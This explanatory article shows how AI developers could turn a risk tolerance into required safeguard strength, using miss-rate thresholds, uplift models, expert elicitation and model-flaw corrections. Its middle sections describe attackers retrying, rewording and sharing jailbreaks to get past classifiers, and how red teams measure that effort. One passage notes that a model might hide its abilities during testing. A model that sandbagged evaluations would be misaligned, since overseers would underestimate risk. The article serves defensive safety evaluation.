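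Aviation regulators also set requirements that go beyond a maximum failure rate. The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is, and it treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. To show this, engineers look for errors in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance that could disable several components at once. Under such a rule, two classifiers trained on the same examples would probably count as one safeguard, and the developer would also need a different kind, even if the classifiers' combined miss rate in tests was below 1 in 100,000. The JAA adds that the absence of a failure in service, however extensive the experience, is never enough to show that the failure is extremely improbable.

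The FAA also restricts how a manufacturer may divide the budget between two components when one could fail unnoticed. In one of its worked examples, a component whose failure can stay hidden for 1,000 hours has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being broken on a given flight. An accident would also require another failure, which has a 2.5 in 10 million chance. The combined probability is one in a billion, but the design is unacceptable because the hidden failure's probability may not exceed 1 in 1,000. An AI developer has a similar problem if its output classifier stops running after a software update and nobody notices. Frequent checks would shorten the time the other safeguards have to work alone.

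Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements of this kind. For instance, an aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. They want the same combination for AI, but concede that fixed requirements are hard to verify when developers cannot list a system's possible behaviours or explain its inner workings.

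### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the control-system standard, groups maximum failure rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table shows them as reproduced by itemis, an engineering software vendor. According to a manual by Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor maker, the per-demand column applies to safeguards needed at most once a year, and the hourly column to those needed more often.

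| Level | Rarely needed: failures per demand | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

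The fifth part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), illustrates several ways to choose a level, some of them numerical and some qualitative. The arithmetic behind a numerical choice is the basic rule again. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every five years, and the tank explodes if the emergency shutdown fails. If the operator tolerates one explosion per 10,000 years, the shutdown may fail on at most

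$$\frac{10^{-4}}{0.2} = 5 \times 10^{-4}$$

of demands, or one in 2,000. This falls within SIL 3. If only one failed shutdown in ten caused an explosion, the limit would rise to one in 200 and SIL 2 would do. The level is coarser than the calculation, though. A shutdown system that failed once in 1,100 demands would also qualify for SIL 3, but it would miss the operator's target.

A level can be misleading without the calculation behind it, because a developer could claim SIL 4, SIL 3 or no level at all for the same hypothetical classifier. Its threshold of 1 in 100,000 per demand is at the strictest end of SIL 4. But it faces 100,000 demands a year, so the hourly column applies. One miss a year is about 1.1 in 10,000 per hour, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. If the developer counted a miss as a dangerous failure only when it led to an attack, the rate would be about 1.1 in 100 million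 per hour, which is SIL 3.

Both industries also hesitate to apply these numbers to software. According to itemis, the figures in IEC 61508 cover random hardware failures, such as a worn-out valve. Mistakes in a specification or a program do not occur at random, so the standard adds requirements for how engineers develop the system. The JAA does not consider its methods directly applicable to software, because nobody can tell how many or what kind of errors remain after testing.

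A classifier is also software, so it does not wear out. It still has a measurable miss rate because the requests it receives vary, but that rate holds only for one operational profile, meaning one distribution of requests.

### Measuring safeguards by the effort they cost attackers

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, and an attacker uses a script to submit 100,000 variations. The chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording or post it online. In the basic rule, N would have to include all of these attempts, and the developer has no good way to predict how many there will be.

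Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the *time* that the safeguards cost an attacker. They call their method an uplift model, because it estimates how much the assistant raises the risk above what it would be without one. The attackers in their example are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means that such a person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in a particular way. The model needs the following inputs:

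- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year;
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt, such as the number of deaths;
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time *t* that attackers invest before they stop;
- *p*<sub>none</sub>*(t)*, the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds if there is no assistant;
- *p*<sub>pre</sub>*(t)*, the chance that it succeeds with an assistant that has no safeguards;
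- *Q*, the number of dangerous requests a novice makes per day when there are no safeguards;
- *E(r)*, the total extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time invested and the chance of success without an assistant. They use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate the number of requests per day and the chance of success with an unguarded assistant. The extra time comes from red-team tests.

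The risk without an assistant and the risk with a guarded one are

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD \int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

and

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f(t)\, dt.$$

Each integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, from those who give up early to those who persist for months. The uplift is the difference,

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}.$$

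At least one text version of the paper has *p*<sub>pre</sub> in the formula for *R*<sub>none</sub>, but by the paper's definitions it should be *p*<sub>none</sub>. With *p*<sub>pre</sub>, the developer would be comparing its guarded assistant with an unguarded one, and the uplift could never be positive.

The success curve for the guarded assistant, *p*<sub>post</sub>, follows from the unguarded one:

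$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose a novice needs ten days to make 30 requests to an unguarded assistant, and getting the same 30 requests past the safeguards takes another 20 days. After 30 days with the guarded assistant, the novice has the same chance of success as after ten days with the unguarded one. The safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success, and some attackers give up before they have made enough requests to succeed.

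Here is an invented example with three groups of attackers, in which safeguards add two months of evasion to every month of work.

| Attackers give up after | Share of attempts | Success without assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
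| Average | | 0.013% | 0.86% | 0.13% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success causes 100 deaths, the expected number of deaths a year is 0.13 without the assistant, 8.6 with the assistant but no safeguards, and 1.3 with the assistant and its safeguards. The safeguards therefore reduce the uplift, meaning the expected deaths the assistant adds, from about 8.5 a year to about 1.2.

If the developer tolerates an uplift of 0.5 deaths a year, these safeguards are too weak. Suppose the developer improves them until each month of work requires eight months of evasion. Someone who persists for nine months would then get only as far as a user facing no safeguards gets in one, which is no better than working without the assistant. Attackers in the other two groups would also gain nothing from it, so the uplift would be zero. The threshold therefore lies between two and eight months of evasion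 per month of work. It specifies how much effort evasion must take and does not limit the share of requests that get through.

To measure this effort, the developer gives its red team a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the pathway. The testers may reword or split up the requests and work on them in any order. A grading scheme scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of how many requests they fulfilled after a given time.

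Account bans would interrupt the test, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. It sets the penalty by having another team measure how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Finally, it combines the testers' curves and extrapolates them.

For persistent attackers, the time needed to succeed is a better measure than the failure rate per request. A script that succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts may take its user just an afternoon. The curve also shows whether success on one request makes the next one easier. For example, a tester who spends three weeks finding a universal jailbreak can then get further answers in almost no time.

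The method also accounts for sharing, because testers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them, as attackers could. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, the measured effort drops for everyone, and any earlier estimate becomes far too optimistic.

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the model. They admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

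1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least the two weeks that count as an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant, and merely spend longer getting past the safeguards.
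6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is questionable because easier success may tempt more people to try. Murray and colleagues have experts estimate how much AI would increase the number of attackers, but the models do not link that number to the probability of success. In the invented example, if the guarded assistant increased attempts from ten to twenty a year, the uplift would rise from about 1.2 deaths a year to about 2.5. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful if attackers exchange jailbreaks or learn from each other's mistakes.

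The effort measure works best when an attack requires many requests over weeks or months. If a threat takes only a few requests, a determined person may be able to spend the time needed to evade the safeguards for each one, and Clymer and colleagues say that such a safety case would be hard to justify. It would also be hard to justify if an attack took only days, because the developer could not respond to a new jailbreak in time.

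They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the developer in their paper is hypothetical. They still consider an uncertain model generally more useful than none, partly because it puts different kinds of protection on the same scale. For instance, a city that prepares for an attack lowers *D*, and the model shows how much less effort the safeguards then have to require.

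### From a general tolerance to a required safeguard

Both the basic rule and the uplift model start from a tolerance for one pathway, but a developer or regulator is more likely to state one for a whole category, such as cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues, who work at the AI risk research group SaferAI, propose to connect the two through a set of representative scenarios. They list four steps:

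1. Identify how the modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents.
2. Translate the general tolerance into a tolerance for that scenario.
3. Work out how strong the safeguards have to be to stay within it.
4. Measure how well the actual safeguards work and compare the result with the requirement.

They state these steps in a single sentence, without a numerical example, but they report applying their modelling method to cyberattacks that use language models and give the detailed results in a companion paper. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it.

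An invented case shows how the four steps could use such a model. Suppose a developer tolerates $100 million a year in added damage from all cybercrime that its AI model assists, and analysts judge that one ransomware scenario represents a tenth of that risk. The tolerance for that scenario is then $10 million a year. Without AI, 40 gangs each make three attempts a year, succeed 2.5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success, for a total of $6 million. With an AI model that has no safeguards, 50 gangs each make four attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, for a total of $20 million. The AI model therefore adds $14 million of damage, which exceeds the tolerance by $4 million. If safeguards affect only the probability of success, they must lower it from 5% to 4%, and the developer would then test whether they do.

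The result depends heavily on the judgement that the scenario represents a tenth of the category. If it represented a fifth, its tolerance would be $20 million and the developer would need no safeguards. If it represented a twentieth, the developer would have to bring the success rate down to 2.75%. Murray and colleagues cannot derive this share from a complete list of scenarios, because there are too many to model. In cybersecurity, their categories of attackers, targets and methods alone give 560 combinations, from which they select a few that are plausible and representative of the field.

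They mostly choose scenarios that resemble past attacks, arguing that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. A developer using their method for a longer period would have to set aside part of its risk tolerance for unprecedented attacks, and could not work out how much from past data.

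## What do uncertain inputs do to the derived rate?

The developer of the hypothetical chatbot divided its tolerance T by N × c to get a threshold of one miss in 100,000. It guessed that N, the number of dangerous requests a year, is 100,000 and that c, the chance that a missed request leads to a mass-casualty attack, is 1 in 10,000. If the true value of N × c is ten times as high, a classifier that exactly meets the threshold allows ten times as much risk as the developer meant to accept.

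Analysts can express their doubt by replacing each figure with a distribution. Suppose the distributions for N and c keep the original figures as medians, and each has a 5% chance of a value more than ten times its median. The threshold then depends on how N and c are related and on how sure the developer wants to be of staying within its tolerance.

### Working out the new threshold

A common choice for quantities like these is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be ten times below the median as ten times above it. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the logarithm of each input has a standard deviation of

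$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{1.645} \approx 1.40.$$

If N and c are independent, meaning that learning one would tell the analysts nothing about the other, the variances of their logarithms add up. The logarithm of Nc then has a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{1.40^2 + 1.40^2} \approx 1.98.$$

The median of Nc is still 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10. Its mean and 95th percentile are much higher:

$$\text{mean} = 10\, e^{s^2/2} \approx 71, \qquad \text{95th percentile} = 10\, e^{1.645 s} \approx 259.5.$$

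The mean exceeds the median because an error upwards by a given factor adds more than an error downwards by the same factor takes away. For example, if Nc were equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, its median would be 10 but its mean would be 37.

The tolerance is one attack per 10,000 years, so the threshold becomes

$$p_{\max} = \frac{10^{-4}}{71} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{10^{-4}}{259.5} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-7}.$$

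A threshold based on the mean allows the classifier to miss one dangerous request in about 710,000, while one based on the 95th percentile allows one in 2.6 million. These thresholds are 7 and 26 times as strict as the one based on the analysts' best guesses, even though those guesses have not changed.

In general, a developer that will accept a probability α of exceeding its tolerance needs a failure rate p for which

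$$\Pr(N p c \le T) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{\max} = \frac{T}{x_{1-\alpha}},$$

where $x_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that Nc stays below with probability 1 − α. A developer that wants to limit the expected number of attacks instead divides T by the mean of Nc.

Treating N and c as independent is a strong assumption. If the model turns out to be more useful for building weapons than the analysts thought, c will be higher, and N may be higher too because more attackers will want to use the model. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation between the logarithms of N and c.

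| Correlation | Mean of Nc, relative to median | 95th percentile, relative to median | Threshold from mean | Threshold from 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 26 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 19 | 54 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The correlation can also be negative. If N is high because many students ask idle questions about pathogens, the average request is less likely to lead to an attack, and the two errors partly cancel out.

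### Median, mean or upper percentile

For independent inputs, the three possible rules give the developer different protection:

| Rule | Threshold | Chance that the risk exceeds T | Expected attacks, relative to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 7.1 |
| Mean | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5% | 0.27 |

If a developer uses the median of the derived rate as its maximum failure rate, it has a 50% chance of exceeding its risk tolerance and a 5% chance of exceeding it by a factor of at least 26. A developer that uses its best guess for every input and ignores the uncertainty faces the same odds, often without realising it.

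The mean suits a tolerance expressed as a frequency. To say how likely an attack is next year, analysts have to average over everything they don't know, and for rare events this average is the mean frequency. But the mean depends heavily on the upper tail of the distribution, which they know least about. If they thought each input's 95th percentile was thirty times its median instead of ten times, the mean of Nc would rise from 7 to 72 times its median.

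An upper percentile limits the chance of exceeding the tolerance but not the size of the excess. Suppose there is a 4% chance that attackers find the model far more useful than expected, in which case the risk is 1,000 times T. The classifier could still pass a 95th-percentile rule, even though the expected number of attacks would be at least 40 times T. The mean can be the stricter rule when uncertainty is very large. For a product of lognormal inputs, the mean is stricter once the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, as it would be with six independent inputs as uncertain as N and c.

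Under *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on using risk models in licensing decisions, plant operators first compare mean values with the acceptance guidelines. The commission then considers how uncertainty could affect that comparison.

Operators also have to allow for what nuclear engineers call state-of-knowledge correlation. When engineers estimate the failure rates of two identical valves from the same data, an error in the data affects both estimates. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, has published guidance on the subject. Suppose each valve's failure probability follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 100. The mean is then 2.7 in 1,000. Squaring that mean puts the chance that both valves fail at 7 in a million, but the correct mean is 50 in a million, even if neither valve's failure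 causes the other's. A chatbot developer would make the same mistake if it multiplied the average miss rates of two classifiers whose test results could be wrong for the same reason.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describes both kinds of rule for AI. A developer could check that either the mean uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold, where uplift is the amount by which a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. The paper leaves the choice to the developer, but recommends a larger study to narrow the interval if it overlaps the threshold.

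That advice works for uplift, because a developer can recruit more test subjects. It works less well for c, because there are hardly any attacks to study. The Berkeley researchers also recommend a margin of safety. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a limit as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody can say how likely a developer who follows it is to stay within the tolerance.

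### A cautious value for every input

A developer that wants to avoid working with distributions might choose a pessimistic value for each input. If it sets both N and c at their 95th percentiles, Nc is 1,000 and the threshold is one miss in 10 million.

The developer would not know how much safety margin this gave. There is a 99% chance that the true Nc is below 1,000 if N and c are independent, but only a 95% chance if they are perfectly correlated. With four such inputs, the pessimistic product is 10,000 times the median. If the inputs are independent, this is the 99.95th percentile, and the true 95th percentile is only 100 times the median, so the developer would be demanding a classifier 100 times better than 95% confidence requires. If all four inputs are perfectly correlated, the pessimistic product is exactly the 95th percentile, and there is no extra margin.

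Analysts rarely tie "pessimistic" to a stated percentile, so one analyst's worst case may be another's 80th percentile. One overlooked input can also offset the caution in all the others. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has the same limitation. Its assumptions are meant to err on the side of overstating risk, but even if they all do, a reader cannot tell by how much the total overstates it.

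Too much caution can also misdirect safety spending. A developer that compares several pathways to harm may spend most of its safety budget on the one with the most pessimistic inputs, which may not be the most dangerous.

### Simulation with one loop or two

The formulas above work because the product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal. Most risk models have no such shortcut, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. In the running example, a computer draws values of N and c at random from their distributions, multiplies them and repeats this 10,000 times. The average of the results estimates the mean of Nc, and the 9,500th smallest estimates the 95th percentile.

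A few very large draws contribute much of the mean, so the simulation needs many draws to estimate it precisely. The standard error of the estimated mean is about 22% with 1,000 draws and 7% with 10,000. More draws reduce this error but not the uncertainty about N or c.

This single loop gives a distribution for the *expected* number of attacks per year. It leaves out chance variation in the actual number. To include that, analysts add a second loop inside the first. The outer loop draws values for what they don't know, and the inner loop keeps those values fixed and simulates many years of chance events. In a study of reactor accidents, for example, the outer loop might vary poorly known properties of the reactor, while the inner loop varies the weather on the day of the accident.

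Suppose the chatbot's classifier misses one dangerous request in 100,000. An attack then happens in about one simulated year in 10,000 if an outer draw gives the median value of Nc, and in about one in 385 if it gives the 95th percentile. If an analyst instead mixed both kinds of uncertainty by drawing new inputs for each simulated year, an attack would happen in about one year in 1,400. That is the right overall probability, but it doesn't show how far better information could change the risk estimate.

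The second loop matters most when the tolerance limits the chance of a very large loss in a year, because that chance can't be worked out from an expected loss. Murray and colleagues use a single loop over the inputs in their scenario-based method for modelling AI risk. They chose it for simplicity and describe the second loop as a possible extension.

### Turning expert opinion into distributions

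Analysts rarely have enough data to derive the distributions for an AI risk model, so they ask experts. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first study the question and answer alone, giving written reasons. They then discuss their disagreements in a workshop and answer alone again. The analysts combine the second answers without requiring the experts to agree.

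For each input, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

Letting experts choose a range and then rate their confidence in it is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Murray and colleagues estimate how AI changes an input by asking experts questions tied to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They might ask how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given coding task were the hardest one its AI model could reliably solve. The answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty give a curve linking benchmark performance to the input, which analysts can use to estimate the risk from a later model without questioning the experts again.

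The analysts then fit a distribution to each answer, taking the best guess as its mode, or most likely value. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean strongly to either side. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they use a PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a mode *m*, a maximum *b* and a mean of

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

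If the number of criminal gangs is most likely 200 but could be anything from 100 to 900, the mean is 300. Murray and colleagues choose *a* and *b* so that the range between the expert's lowest and highest plausible values has the probability the expert stated under the distribution, rather than using those two values directly as *a* and *b*.

A Bayesian network connects the inputs. It is a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it, such as from a benchmark score to the chance that an attacker breaks into a computer network. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. The simulation starts from the benchmark scores and follows the arrows to the total expected harm.

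In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions, because an expert who is pessimistic about one input is often pessimistic about others. In an invented example, one expert thinks that N is 10,000 and c is 1 in 100,000, so Nc is 0.1. Another thinks that N is a million and c is 1 in 1,000, so Nc is 1,000. If each run uses one expert, the mean of Nc is about 500. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each input, the mean would be about 255 and the threshold about twice as lenient.

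Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. For example, they lowered the chance that attackers who had broken in could collect the files they wanted from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three, but he had been warned that the scenario might contain false values, and he called two of the inflated estimates only "a little high". The test shows that experts can catch large errors, but it had only one reviewer and three changes, and it didn't measure how accurate experts' own estimates are.

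### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive trial of this method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's top hacking unit, including ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. For each scenario, they compared expected annual damage with no AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with an AI able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

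The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For a scenario about ransomware against small companies, each expert had to give 50 sets of answers per round, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of AI ability. The work takes weeks or months, so human experts estimated the effect of AI for that scenario only.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the role of five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

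The estimates suggest that the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. A system that solved every benchmark task would increase it further. Depending on the scenario, the largest factor was an increase in the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage per attack, but never the number of attempts per attacker.

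In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than in the estimates without AI. A more confident estimator can lower the estimated risk without changing its best guess. For a lognormal input with a fixed median, reducing the 95th percentile from ten times the median to three times lowers the mean from 2.7 to 1.25 times the median.

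The human experts also varied in how they handled uncertainty. They tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, but the correlation, which averaged 0.38, varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. For one input, an expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the estimate without it. In another case, an expert gave the same estimate for an input at every level of AI ability. Agreement with the group doesn't prove accuracy either, since all nine experts could be wrong.

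The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some thought better AI would bring in new ransomware gangs. Others replied that established groups demand deposits from new partners and victims pay only gangs with a reputation, so the main barrier is not technical. A benchmark of hacking tasks does little to settle this. The disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, perhaps because nobody has seen what criminals would do with a system that can do them.

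On the one scenario that both human experts and the language model estimated, their probabilities differed by 6% on average and at most 15%. But the language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The experts' uncertainty about extreme outcomes grew with the AI's ability, while the language model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

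If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. A threshold derived from a tenfold underestimate of Nc would be ten times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

The study also does not set a failure-rate threshold. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, as if there were no safeguards. The researchers propose adding a factor for the chance that attackers get this access, and a classifier's miss rate would enter the model through that factor.

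### Why extreme harm is probably underestimated

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the *average* of each input, such as the average damage per attack, and not the spread of individual attacks. An accurate average would include rare disasters, but people struggle to account for these intuitively. Murray and colleagues therefore expect their method to understate fat-tailed risks, where rare extreme events make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

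Suppose ten attacks succeed each year. Each causes $1 million of damage, except for one in 1,000, which causes $1 billion. The expected damage is about $20 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the damage is $10 million. An expert who looked at the past ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing no extreme attack, and might confidently give a range around $10 million. That estimate would be half the expected damage, and a decision-maker would not learn that there is a 1% chance each year of losing more than $1 billion.

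The PERT distribution adds to the problem because it has a fixed maximum, which can be at most about 2.2 times its 95th percentile. In the running example's lognormal distribution for N, values beyond that point contribute about a fifth of the mean. The PERT distribution cannot represent that N, because its 95th percentile can be at most about 3.5 times its median, while N's is ten times its median. Combining several experts' estimates widens the overall distribution only if at least one expert considers extreme values. The beta distribution's limits don't cause this problem, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

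Leaving out correlations between inputs also tends to make the risk look too small. The method preserves differences between pessimistic and optimistic experts, and the shared benchmark scores link some inputs. But within one expert's answers, the method doesn't make the number of attackers rise with their chance of success. In the running example, ignoring a correlation of 0.5 between N and c would make the threshold derived from the mean 2.7 times too lenient.

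### Which input is most worth measuring

Sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. In the running example, N and c contribute equally, but the developer can estimate N by having people review a sample of conversations. Suppose the review leaves the median at 100,000 and lowers the 95th percentile from ten times the median to twice the median. If N and c are independent, the threshold derived from the 95th percentile of Nc rises from 3.9 to 9.0 in 10 million. An unchanged classifier that misses 8 in 10 million would therefore fail before the review and pass after it.

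Even an exact count of requests, N, would then raise the threshold only to 10 in 10 million, because c now accounts for 92% of the remaining variance on the logarithmic scale. If the developer could narrow c to the same degree as N, the threshold would rise to 38 in 10 million. Measuring c is therefore now most worthwhile, but c is also the hardest input to measure.

Better information can also lower the threshold. If the review showed that N was probably 500,000, with the same relative uncertainty, the threshold would fall to 1.8 in 10 million. If the classifier missed 1 in 100 dangerous requests, neither measurement would be likely to change the decision, because that rate is far above all of these thresholds.

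For their cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total risk changes, on average, when one input becomes known. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, so measuring any one of them would not remove most of it.

Tests may underestimate what an AI model can do, and Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to dominate the other inputs once analysts include it. It could happen because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model concealed its abilities. Either would make the estimates too low in every scenario at once.

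## What if the risk model itself is wrong?

The thresholds worked out so far for the hypothetical chatbot's classifier all depend on the structure of the risk model being correct. Suppose the classifier just meets its original threshold of one miss per 100,000 dangerous requests. Under the model, the risk of a mass-casualty attack is then 1 in 10,000 per year, which is exactly the developer's tolerance. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), such a figure is only the probability of disaster given that the analysis is sound.

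Let $f$ be the chance that the analysis is flawed, $R_{\text{sound}}$ the risk if it is sound and $R_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is not. The overall risk is then

$$R = (1 - f)\,R_{\text{sound}} + f\,R_{\text{flawed}}.$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer's analysis is flawed, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100 per year. This would be the case if, for example, the test requests were so much easier than real ones that the true miss rate was 1 in 1,000. The total is

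$$0.99 \times 10^{-4} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 2 \times 10^{-4},$$

or twice the tolerance. The second term alone is 1 in 10,000. A better figure inside the model cannot bring the total below that, even if the model's own estimate drops to zero.

The table applies the same 1% chance of a flaw and the same 1 in 100 risk to other estimates.

| Risk according to the model | Total risk | Increase |
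|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 times |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, but it swamps any claim that a catastrophe is extremely improbable.

Whether a stricter threshold helps depends on what is wrong with the risk model. If the analysts' estimate of c, the chance that a missed request leads to an attack, is 100 times too low, halving the miss rate halves both terms. The developer can then get back within its tolerance with a threshold of five misses in a million. But if the analysts have overlooked thieves who could copy the AI model and run it without the classifier, lowering the miss rate doesn't change the second term.

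The developer reserved 20% of its risk tolerance, or 2 in 100,000 per year, for pathways that nobody had modelled. If the risk under a flawed analysis is 1 in 100, this reserve is large enough only if the chance of a flaw is 0.2% or less.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Every model simplifies and is therefore wrong in some respect, but Ord and colleagues count an analysis as flawed only if it is inadequate for its purpose. They look for three kinds of error. First, the underlying theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. Second, the theory may be right but the model too narrow. American physicists predicted 4 to 8 megatons for a 1954 nuclear test and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Third, the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars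 probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues looked to other fields for rough error rates. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription. None of these figures measures errors in risk models. Retractions leave out errors that nobody noticed, and many rounding errors are harmless. Still, these rates make it hard to defend putting the chance of a flaw in a risk model much below 1 in 1,000.

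Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for a particle collider on Long Island took about 30 steps to show that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The analysis did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be around to observe the opposite. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion, so a flawed argument can still reach a reassuring conclusion that holds up.

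A developer could plant errors in an AI risk model and count how many the reviewers find. If they found eight of ten planted errors and four real ones, about one real error would probably remain, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. The trial in which Murray and colleagues falsified three probabilities was too small for this purpose, because a reviewer who overlooks 30% of errors would still have about a one in three chance of catching all three. Planting errors also does little to reveal pathways missing from the model.

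The risk *given* a flaw is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use. A critic can fairly call the whole correction a guess, but leaving it out is also a guess, because it amounts to setting the second term to zero.

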